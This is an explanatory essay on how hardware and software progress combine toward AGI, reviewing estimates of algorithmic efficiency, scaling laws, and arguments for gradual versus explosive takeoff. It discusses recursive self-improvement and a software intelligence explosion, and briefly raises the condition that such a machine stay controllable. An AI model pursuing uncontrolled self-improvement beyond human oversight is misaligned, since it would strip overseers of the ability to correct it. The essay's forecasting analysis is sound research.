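# Joint progress of hardware and software toward AGI, and whether the path is smooth or sudden

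## Hardware, software and what a smooth path means

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) comes from more computing power and better ways of using it, which people in the field call hardware and software. Over the past decade, the two have advanced together. Researchers disagree about what will happen as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the level of a typical person across most intellectual work. Some expect advances in hardware and software to keep driving each other, so that AI improves in many modest steps. Others expect AI systems to take over the work of improving AI, after which the steps could become very large or very frequent.

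### What counts as hardware and what as software

The basic unit of computing work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The compute used to train a model depends on how many operations each chip performs per second, how many chips the developer uses and how long the training lasts. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI from the research group Epoch AI, takes Nvidia's H100 chip as a benchmark, at about 10¹⁵ operations per second and $30,000 each. Ten thousand such chips running for a hundred days could in principle perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. Real training runs achieve less because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Developers can increase compute by buying better chips, buying more of them or training for longer, but training time is limited in practice because a model that takes three years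 to train is out of date by the time it is finished.

Software is nearly everything else. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) includes under software a model's architecture, the algorithm that trains it, the methods for obtaining good data, and the prompting, fine-tuning and "scaffolding" that let a trained model use tools or work alongside other copies. Data is a borderline case. More text of the same kind usually goes with more compute, since the model needs more operations to process it, but better-chosen text counts as software because it makes the model more capable for the same number of operations.

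Developers use training compute to produce a model, inference compute to run it, and research compute to test which ideas to use in the next training run. Training is a fixed cost, since a developer pays it once and can then copy the finished model without limit, but every use of the model adds to the cost of inference. The amount of inference compute also determines how many copies can work at once. Research compute is hard to economise on, because small experiments can mislead and the large ones needed to check their results are expensive. According to a post in Epoch AI's newsletter, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, found that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

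Training and inference can partly replace each other, because a model that spends longer on a problem often does better. In *GATE* the capability of a system corresponds to

training compute × (inference multiplier)^(1/m),

where m lies between about 1 and 2. With m = 2, a model trained on 10³⁰ FLOP and given 100 times the usual inference performs like one trained on 10³¹. The exchange works only over a few factors of ten. Beyond that a task is simply too hard for the model, however long it runs, and the developer has to train a bigger one.

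### Scaling laws and effective compute

A scaling law describes how a model's prediction errors fall along a smooth curve as compute, data and model size grow. Researchers found this pattern by training models of many sizes. The curve is approximately a power law, so multiplying compute by a given factor cuts the error by about the same percentage each time. For example, if ten times the compute cuts the error by 10 percent, the error falls from 1.00 to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73 as compute rises 10-fold, 100-fold and 1,000-fold. Each improvement takes ten times as much compute as the one before it.

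These laws have made AI development unusually predictable, but they have limits. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, notes that simple scaling laws sometimes break down, and that developers must increase data along with model size to get the full benefit. Scaling laws also predict only a model's error, not what a model with that error can do.

Effective compute measures hardware and software progress on a single scale. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from new training methods. If a new method reaches the old level of performance with a third of the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 3. A developer who adopts it and uses as much compute as before gets the same performance as one who uses the old method with three times the compute.

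If training compute grows 4-fold in a year and software efficiency grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12-fold. Counting in doublings gives software's share of that growth, because doublings can be added. A 4-fold rise is 2 doublings and a 3-fold rise is about 1.58, for a total of 3.58. Software therefore accounts for 1.58 of the 3.58 doublings, or about 44 percent (log 3 ÷ log 12 ≈ 0.44).

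Published estimates have a similar form. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for growing investment and 3 for better algorithms, get 11.25, and round down to a tenfold rise in effective compute each year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimates that effective compute for the largest experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates 22 billion-fold growth since 2014, with slightly under two-thirds from physical compute.

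If software supplied 44 percent of last year's growth, that 44 percent would not necessarily remain if developers stopped buying chips, because some of the software gains may have depended on the new chips. The measure also credits an innovation with the same efficiency gain at every scale, although some innovations help far more in large training runs than in small ones. It also handles distillation badly. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one and so reaches a known level of performance with very little compute. According to the Epoch AI post, this does not give the developer access to levels that no model has yet reached, but the measure counts the efficiency gain like any other.

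### The co-scaling argument

Co-scaling is progress in which hardware gains and software gains each make the next gain in the other possible. The argument that it leads to a gradual path has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Growth in hardware lets researchers try algorithms that they could not have tried, or could not have recognised as useful, on smaller machines.
2. Better algorithms raise the value of hardware, because each chip now yields more capability.
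3. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for the next round of chips and research.
4. Every round takes time, and no input can run far ahead of the rest: ideas wait for chips to test them, chips wait for money, and money waits for products that customers want.
5. Therefore capability rises in many modest steps.

There is decent support for the claim that hardware progress enables algorithmic progress. The Epoch AI post suggests that two important recent techniques, training on human feedback and training models to reason at length before they answer, would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2 but became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. *Scale-dependent* innovations link hardware and algorithms even more closely, because their compute-equivalent gain grows with the amount of compute used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025)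 attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two such innovations, though it extrapolates from much smaller experiments.

The effect of algorithms on the value of hardware is mostly arithmetic. If a dollar buys H operations a year, and software makes each operation worth S of the old ones, then effective compute costs 1/(H × S) dollars per unit, so doubling S halves the price. *GATE* adds that a better algorithm improves every chip already in the data centre, while a better chip helps only those who buy it. The model also includes the link through revenue, in which AI automates tasks, output rises, and part of the output goes back into chips and research.

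None of this yet shows that the steps will be modest. A loop in which each gain finances the next can also speed up, and *GATE*, which includes such loops, can produce accelerating growth under some settings. The case for modest steps depends on the claim that every input has to wait for the others. That has been a fair description of the industry so far, and the main disagreement is whether it will stay true once AI does the research.

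### Good's intelligence explosion

The classic statement of the rival view comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In 1965 Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", leaving human intelligence far behind. Later writers still start from this passage, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in a long analysis of the economics of such an explosion and Salvaggio (2026) in a sceptical essay, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

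The claim that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make is often quoted without its condition. Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* includes the condition, which is that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under ...".

An earlier version, in Good (1962), describes the mechanism in more detail. Good imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, then spending slightly more to reach "the baby Newton". People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. In present terms, Good expected the machine to improve hardware and efficiency together.

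Good considered it more likely than not that all this would happen in the twentieth century, and it did not. The missed date does not refute his argument, but the word "unquestionably" is too strong. A machine's ability to design a better successor does not determine how much better the successor will be. If the first redesign brings a 50 percent improvement and each later one brings half the percentage gain of the one before, the machines keep improving but never exceed about 2.4 times the starting level. An explosion requires designers to improve fast enough to keep up with the growing difficulty of the design.

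Today's versions mostly concern AI research. The British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research work to AI systems, and "recursive self-improvement" for the point at which the process needs no human intervention. It adds that progress could slow down as well as speed up. Forethought describes a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while the stock of hardware stays fixed. This case challenges the co-scaling argument most directly, because it could proceed without new chips or the revenue to buy them.

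### Fast, accelerating and sudden

Forethought also stresses that its scenario needs no discontinuous jump in capabilities, only ordinary software improvements that feed back into research. This is confusing if one equates "smooth" with "slow", because progress can be continuous and still fast.

- Is progress *fast*? This asks how much changes in a month or a year.
- Does it *accelerate*? This asks whether the growth rate itself rises. A quantity that doubles every year adds more each year than the year before, but its growth rate is constant. Acceleration in the sense that matters here means that the doublings come closer together.
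- Does it *jump*? A jump, or discontinuity, delivers at once what the earlier trend would have taken many years to deliver.

An invented example makes the difference plain. Each column gives the effective compute of the leading AI system, starting from 1.

| End of year | Slow, steady | Fast, steady | Accelerating | Sudden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 8 | 4 |
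| 3 | 8 | 512 | 64 | 8,192 |
| 4 | 16 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 16,384 |
| 5 | 32 | 32,768 | 32,768 | 32,768 |

The last three paths all reach 32,768 times the starting effective compute after five years. On the fast, steady path, effective compute grows 8-fold every year, or about 4 percent a week, so no single week brings a dramatic change. On the accelerating path, the yearly growth factor doubles each year, from 2 in the first year to 32 in the fifth, and even in the final year the rise is only about 1 percent a day. On the sudden path, effective compute doubles every year, as on the slow path, but on a single day in the third year a discovery multiplies it by 1,024, the equivalent of ten years of doubling.

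Someone who looked only at the year-end figures could easily mistake the accelerating path for a jump. The difference matters in practice because a continuous path produces intermediate systems between those measurements, which people can study, if only briefly.

Several writers distinguish the speed of AI progress from its continuity. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* sets out the practical differences between a discontinuous takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it) and one that is fast but continuous. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares fast, continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent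 of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper argue that a laboratory whose AI can fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold and might have vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

Whether progress looks smooth or sudden also depends on what one measures. Effective compute can grow smoothly while a particular skill changes abruptly. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes the task about 11 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it completes the task about 90 percent of the time. Accuracy on each step may have improved gradually, but anyone who tracks only finished tasks sees the system go from nearly useless to reliable. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute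 would bring linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth, or something in between.

### What AGI marks

Writers in this debate treat AGI as a milestone on the way to takeoff, but they place it at different points. Genewein and colleagues define it as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. They reserve "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every field. Since current systems are already superhuman at many things and weak at others, the first AGI by this definition will far exceed human level in much of what it does.

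Forethought uses a different milestone, AI that can do every task involved in AI research and development. This milestone is more useful for questions about takeoff because the feedback loop depends on research ability. A system could automate AI research while still falling short of an ordinary person at some unrelated task, so takeoff could begin before AI meets the median-human definition of AGI.

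## How much hardware and software have each contributed

Dividing the growth of effective compute between hardware and software requires a growth rate for each. Analysts know the hardware rate fairly well because they can estimate how many operations went into each training run. They cannot measure software progress this way, so researchers infer it from the improvement that extra compute does not explain. Their estimates differ by more than a factor of ten.

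### The growth of training compute

Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute in the largest training runs grew about 4-fold a year over the past decade. A more recent estimate, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (last updated in November 2026), is 5-fold a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4- to 6-fold. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months and has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives a central figure of 5-fold a year.

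Better chips account for only about a quarter of this growth, measured in doublings. A dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Developers have scaled up mostly by spending more on extra chips and longer runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs. It expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, because those over about nine months make little economic sense.

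### Two ways of measuring software progress

The simpler method is to fix a level of capability and track the least compute needed to reach it. A researcher picks a benchmark score, lists the models that reached it with their release dates and training compute, and keeps only those that needed less compute than any earlier model on the list. When compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, these models fall roughly along a line, and its slope is the rate of software progress. If the first model took 10²⁴ operations and another took 10²² two years later, the requirement fell 100-fold, or 10-fold a year. The method requires very few assumptions, but a line may be based on only two or three models.

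The alternative is to fit an equation to many models at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) first combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability scale. The scale is meant to outlast any single benchmark, since most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. It assumes that scores on a benchmark follow an S-shaped curve as capability increases, passing 50 percent where a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI now publishes a continuously updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

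Ho and colleagues then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k log F + b.

In this model, k measures how much capability a developer gains by multiplying compute, and b is the quality of the software. Compute and software have improved together, so a simple fit cannot separate their effects. The researchers therefore looked at families of models that one developer had trained at several sizes with the same recipe. Within a family, b stays constant, so the slope of capability against log compute gives k. The average k across three families of Meta's Llama models was 0.168.

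Once k is fixed, b can be calculated for every other model from its capability and compute. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. If capability stays the same, k log F can fall by that amount, so the compute required falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

### Early results

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), the first broad survey, predates language models. It covers logic problems, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, industrial optimisation and machine learning. Where the data allowed, Grace estimated algorithmic progress by subtracting the rough contribution of faster machines from overall progress. By this estimate, gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware.

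Rates of improvement vary widely around these averages. Solvers for one kind of optimisation problem roughly doubled in speed every year on the same hardware, while winners of the logic-solving competitions improved by only 5 to 15 percent a year. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, perhaps half of it from better hardware. Grace also warned that people tend to write about the algorithms that have improved fastest, and that easily measured skills may improve faster than the ones we care about. Both warnings also apply to the newer work.

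*Measuring hardware overhang* later tested chess more carefully. The modern program Stockfish, running on a desktop chip from 1994, played as well as the supercomputer Deep Blue did when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The improvement in software was worth about two orders of magnitude of compute, or ten years. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes the reverse experiment, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano had requested.

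Such tests allow a comparison with Fritz, the program that won the world computer championship in 1995. With modern software, a team could have won that tournament using about one-fiftieth of the compute. With modern hardware and the old software, it could have won for far less than a thousandth of the computing cost. By this measure, hardware contributed much more. If the target is instead the playing strength of 2015, software gets most of the credit, because an old program gains less and less from each doubling of compute and practically no amount of hardware would bring it to that level. Both answers are correct, because hardware's share of the progress in chess depends on which level of play is the target.

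Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI re-implemented 15 popular image recognition models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. It halved every 16 months, somewhat faster than the two-year doubling of transistor density that OpenAI gave for comparison. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that this result also depends on the target. Old models can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, which makes software look unimportant, but they may be unable to reach a hard one at any realistic budget, and software then appears to explain nearly all the progress.

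The standard figure for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, an earlier paper led by Ho. The paper used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 to fit an equation relating prediction error to model size, amount of data and date. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every 8 months (90 percent interval about 2 to 22 months), which is close to a 3-fold reduction a year.

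### Current estimates

Most newer estimates are higher than 3-fold, partly because they include some of the gains from post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. One of these, the 6-fold figure in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is fragile because the calculation divides by k, which varies between the Llama families. The Llama 2 models imply 4-fold progress a year and the Llama 3.1 models 20-fold. Ho and colleagues say they do not know why Llama 3.1 is so different and are more suspicious of it.

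In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied the fixed-capability method to models from 2023 to 2025. Scher took capability scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and fitted a separate line at each five-point step. The slopes ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16-fold. An average that gave more weight to levels with more models was 57-fold.

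As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used roughly a tenth of the training compute and did better on benchmarks. That implies an efficiency gain of at least 40-fold a year, though Scher had already noticed that this pair was unusually efficient. After weighing the other literature, Scher settled on an estimate of 20-fold a year.

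In a review of this work published by Epoch AI in February 2026, Ho gave a best guess of 10-fold a year for all training, including post-training. The review also lists a 3-fold estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

| Estimate | Coverage | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%, recalculated on newer data) |
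| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (across Llama families) |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |
| Scher, overall judgement | Catching up with earlier models | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |

Later publications have not narrowed the range. *The Closing Window*, an AI governance paper from August 2026, gives a range of 3- to 60-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) reports that existing estimates still differ by an order of magnitude. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, learning this rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together.

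The shares of hardware and software are less uncertain than the rates, because they depend on the logarithms of those rates. If compute grows 5-fold a year, software that improves 2-fold a year supplies 30 percent of the doublings in effective compute. If software improves 10-fold a year, it supplies 59 percent, and at 50-fold, 71 percent. Neither contribution is negligible anywhere in Ho's 80 percent interval. The forecaster Eli Lifland arrived at a similar split in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, where he estimated 6.3-fold growth from software and 4.5-fold from compute, which makes software's share about 55 percent. The same page gives Ho's informal estimate of that share as about half.

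### What could be wrong with the estimates

Scher's figures measure catch-up, meaning how quickly others can reproduce a capability with less compute after someone has reached it. Frontier progress is how much further the best developers could get with the same compute. Catch-up is probably faster, because followers know that the goal is attainable, may know roughly how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs. The frontier rate matters more for predicting how AI will improve once it leads the research, but it is harder to measure because it depends on what earlier methods would have achieved at compute levels where nobody tested them.

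The fixed-capability method also overstates software progress when the first model to reach a capability level was trained inefficiently. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first model in Scher's data to reach one of the levels, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less compute. Software efficiency did not improve tenfold in that week. One critic suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, both reputed to be inefficient, accounted for the whole result. When Scher removed them, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold. This answers the critic's specific objection, but estimates that range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold are not a precise measurement.

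Whitfill (2025) describes a subtler weakness of the statistical approach in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Some laboratories have better software than others in any given year, and each chooses how much compute and data to use partly based on how good its software is. *Algorithmic progress in language models* assumes that all laboratories have equally good software in a given year, so its equation attributes gains to the wrong cause.

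If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best software, the equation attributes their whole advantage to compute, because compute is the only part it measures. It therefore overestimates the effect of compute and makes software progress look slower than it is. The error reverses if a laboratory with superior software can lead the market on a modest budget while a weaker rival spends heavily on compute to keep up. The equation then underestimates the effect of compute and makes software progress look too fast. Whitfill ran simulations, using data size for simplicity, in which the true rate was 45 percent a year. The standard method returned 16.5 percent or 93 percent, depending on the direction of the correlation.

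One comparison suggests that the published rate of software progress is too high. In experiments that hold the software fixed, the exponent that describes how error falls with more data is about 0.37. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated it at about 0.04. The rate of software progress is a ratio with this exponent in the denominator, so the published rate, measured on a log scale, could be about nine times too large. If so, a reported 3-fold yearly gain would actually be about 13 percent.

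It would be a mistake to take that number literally, and Whitfill calls it a first-pass argument.

The original paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its dataset. Direct comparisons also point to faster progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. From this comparison, Epoch AI estimates progress of 2- to 5-fold a year.

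Missing data on post-training pushes the estimates in both directions. Developers rarely disclose how much compute this stage uses. Studies of pre-training alone leave out the benefits of post-training, which are large. By one estimate in Epoch AI's review, early reasoning models brought roughly a 10-fold efficiency gain on science and mathematics tests. Studies that use benchmark scores capture some of the benefit but usually omit the compute used to achieve it. Scher thinks this omitted compute was under a tenth of the total for most models in the dataset, though not for Grok 4. Reasoning models also shift costs from training to use. The smaller Qwen model in Scher's comparison costs more to run than the older one because it writes many more words before it answers.

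Prices are a rough check on estimates of algorithmic progress, since they reflect the cost of running a model as well as training it. Gundlach and colleagues, whose price study Scher cites, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. After controlling for competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed about 3-fold a year to algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with a guess of about 4-fold from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Scher treats falling prices as a small reason to favour lower estimates.

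Developers also tune their models to benchmarks. A newer model trained on questions much like those in the test will match an older model's score with less compute, but without matching its general ability. Ho expects this to inflate the estimates somewhat, but not by much, because models' skills carry over to other tasks. Nobody has a good measurement of how much they carry over.

### Data or algorithms

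If software became 10 times more efficient each year, it would have become about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of late 2024. Yet the two models have broadly similar designs. Epoch AI's review offers two explanations. A few innovations may yield much larger gains at larger scale, as the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest, or most of the improvement may have come from data.

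Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most algorithmic progress comes from better training data. His main evidence is that Qwen3 is vastly better than Llama 2, although the two have practically the same architecture and training set-up. Millidge attributes the improvement almost entirely to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on enormous quantities of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, all close to the tasks used to test models. Spending on data also supports this view. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories as far as Millidge could tell.

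Millidge admits that this argument rests more on experience in the field than on measurement. If it is right, it weakens the case for very fast progress, because some apparent efficiency gains would come from preparing models for the tests. Millidge still thinks algorithms matter, and cites reinforcement learning and new optimisers as signs that algorithms' share of progress may be growing.

Distillation shows how large the gains from data can be. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the language model BERT with about 3 percent of the compute. Part of this reduction is only apparent, because the figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find rapid progress, so distillation cannot fully explain that progress.

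Millidge proposed testing this directly by training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, published such an experiment in September 2026 as *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They chose one public training recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data improved results as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching from the 2019 recipe (GPT-2) to the 2025 recipe (OLMo-2) improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

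Whitfill's objection does not apply to Patel and Han, because they set the compute themselves. Their overall rate, 1.57-fold a year for recipe and data together, is much lower than the others. Over six years it compounds to about 15-fold, well short of the 44-fold expected if the separate gains multiplied. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, but their evidence is that the effects on benchmark scores roughly add, which does not mean that the compute savings multiply.

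The experiment is also tiny by current standards. The largest training runs exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, ten million times as much. Patel and Han themselves give two good reasons to expect a different balance at that scale. First, a small model has limited capacity, so it benefits from carefully selected training data, whereas a large one can absorb more mediocre text. Second, many advances in model design keep huge training runs stable or fit them into memory, and a small experiment doesn't capture this benefit.

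The choice of benchmark also matters. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse in Patel and Han's tests than the older and much smaller OpenWebText. They suspect that most of this material does little to help a model answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A programming test could have ranked the datasets differently.

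The experiment gives good evidence that better web text drove most of the efficiency gains in small-scale pre-training. It does not measure data's contribution to the leading models, which also depend on reinforcement learning, synthetic examples and expert-written material, none of which Patel and Han tested.

How much software progress comes from better data affects how closely software depends on hardware. A laboratory can filter text or commission better examples without buying a larger cluster. Epoch AI's review notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which fits an explanation based on data better than one based on scale. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out that automated researchers could test many such improvements by experiment, so this kind of progress might speed up a great deal. But most of the datasets that Patel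 and Han compared are selections from the same archive of the web, and choosing more carefully from a fixed stock can bring only limited gains.

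## How more hardware leads to better algorithms

In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that algorithms seemed to have improved about as fast as computer hardware. This was a strange coincidence, because hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, far faster progress than in almost any other technology. On one production-planning problem, computers became 43 million times faster in 15 years. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, or roughly 10 doublings, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000, or roughly 15 doublings. In simulations of many bodies attracting one another, such as the stars in a galaxy, hardware contributed a factor of 10⁷ over three decades and software a factor of 10¹⁰.

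The similarity is odd because huge companies develop chips through tightly coordinated research, while many small groups write algorithms and copy from one another. Hanson considered four explanations. Digital technologies may generally improve fast, but many do not. Better programming tools may help both fields, though people in neither field gave them much of the credit. Better algorithms may drive hardware progress behind the scenes, but he had not heard it described that way. Or hardware may drive algorithms, because there are always plenty of decent ideas and most are too expensive to explore until computers get cheaper.

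The last explanation fitted best with what Hanson knew of algorithm design, and it can be tested. By 2013 chips were no longer getting much faster at doing one thing after another, but they were still getting better at doing many things at once. If the explanation is right, progress should have slowed for algorithms that work one step at a time but continued at the same rate for those that do many things at once. Deep learning, which spreads its work over thousands of processors, has kept improving, though one success is weak evidence. Hanson's most important conclusion for takeoff was that if progress in algorithms depends on progress in hardware, a program that improves its own algorithms is less likely to make huge gains.

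He soon added a second way hardware could help. People may already know the better algorithm but have no machine large enough to make it worthwhile. Suppose an old method takes n² steps on a problem of size n, and a new one takes 1,000 × n. On a problem of size 100, the new method is ten times slower. At size 1,000 the two are equally fast, and at size one million the new method is 1,000 times faster, without any further invention.

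More hardware can help researchers discover better algorithms and can increase the gains from algorithms they already have. The evidence for the second effect is stronger.

### An idea that waited for hardware

Neural networks are the standard example of a good idea that came too early. Researchers invented backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors, in 1963 and later reinvented it twice. By 1989 they had combined it with deep convolutional networks, the design that later transformed image recognition. The wider field adopted deep networks only about three decades after researchers had developed most of the components.

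In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) attributes much of the delay to unsuitable processors. Training a network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. General-purpose processors (CPUs) did this badly because all their data had to pass through a narrow channel to memory. Graphics processors (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, perform many simple multiplications at once. Researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

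Hooker uses "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Chips specialised for today's neural networks make those networks cheaper and put unusual designs at a disadvantage. Hooker's example is capsule networks, an alternative approach to image recognition that is hard to train on these chips because it relies on less common operations. More hardware may therefore speed up research in one direction while making it more expensive to try another. Hooker admits that this is difficult to test, since nobody knows how a neglected idea would have done on different machines.

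### How much compute discoveries have needed

The history of neural networks is only one case. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute was used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation.

Many algorithmic innovations took surprisingly little compute to develop. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, reported experiments totalling about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight GPUs. A single H100 at full speed could repeat them in about 11 hours. Barnett estimates that about half the innovations would have been possible even if no project could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or more than eight H100s at a time.

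However, among innovations that needed a meaningful number of operations, the total number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.9 to 3.4). Compute per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers must also have been spending more. A 2024 paper on training models to predict several words at once used nearly 10,000 times as much compute as the Transformer paper. If the trend lasts until 2028, the median innovation will take about 10²⁴ operations and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s.

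A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation to develop, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same calculation and researchers could check them in a few steps without training a whole model. But some of these required a lot of hardware for a short time. Developing ZeRO, a method of dividing the memory needed for training among many chips, used hardware equivalent to about fifty H100s, because such a method is hard to develop without many chips.

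Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. That is evidence against a strong version of the discovery argument, in which finding good ideas requires ever larger machines. But the estimates leave out failed experiments, which may have used most of the compute, and many of the later tests that showed an idea still worked in a large model. They also leave out post-training and anything the leading companies kept secret. On the other hand, the estimates may overstate how much compute was needed, because researchers who have plenty of it don't try very hard to save it. Some of the growth in compute use over time may simply reflect how much hardware they had.

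Experiments have also grown more slowly than the models that benefit from them. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about 5-fold a year, so the typical published experiment in Barnett's collection has shrunk by about half each year relative to those runs. Researchers can rely on such small experiments only if the results still carry over to large models, or if someone else pays for the large tests.

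### From small models to large ones

A group at the University of Chicago studied whether innovations carry over from small models to large ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gives the details, and *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) summarises the work for Epoch AI. The group divided innovations into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large models. They tested several of each on small versions of GPT-2, including one with about 165 million parameters, roughly a tenth as many as the original.

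Three compute-independent innovations together gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5. These were layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady size; rotary embeddings, which encode the order of words; and FlashAttention, which makes better use of a chip's memory. The compute-dependent innovations made the small models worse or did not help them, but results improved as the models grew.

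Multi-query attention, a compute-dependent innovation, saves memory by letting several parts of a model share stored information. When it appeared in 2019, researchers mostly tested it on small models that had memory to spare, so it looked unimportant. Developers of much larger models later adopted it because memory had become a serious constraint.

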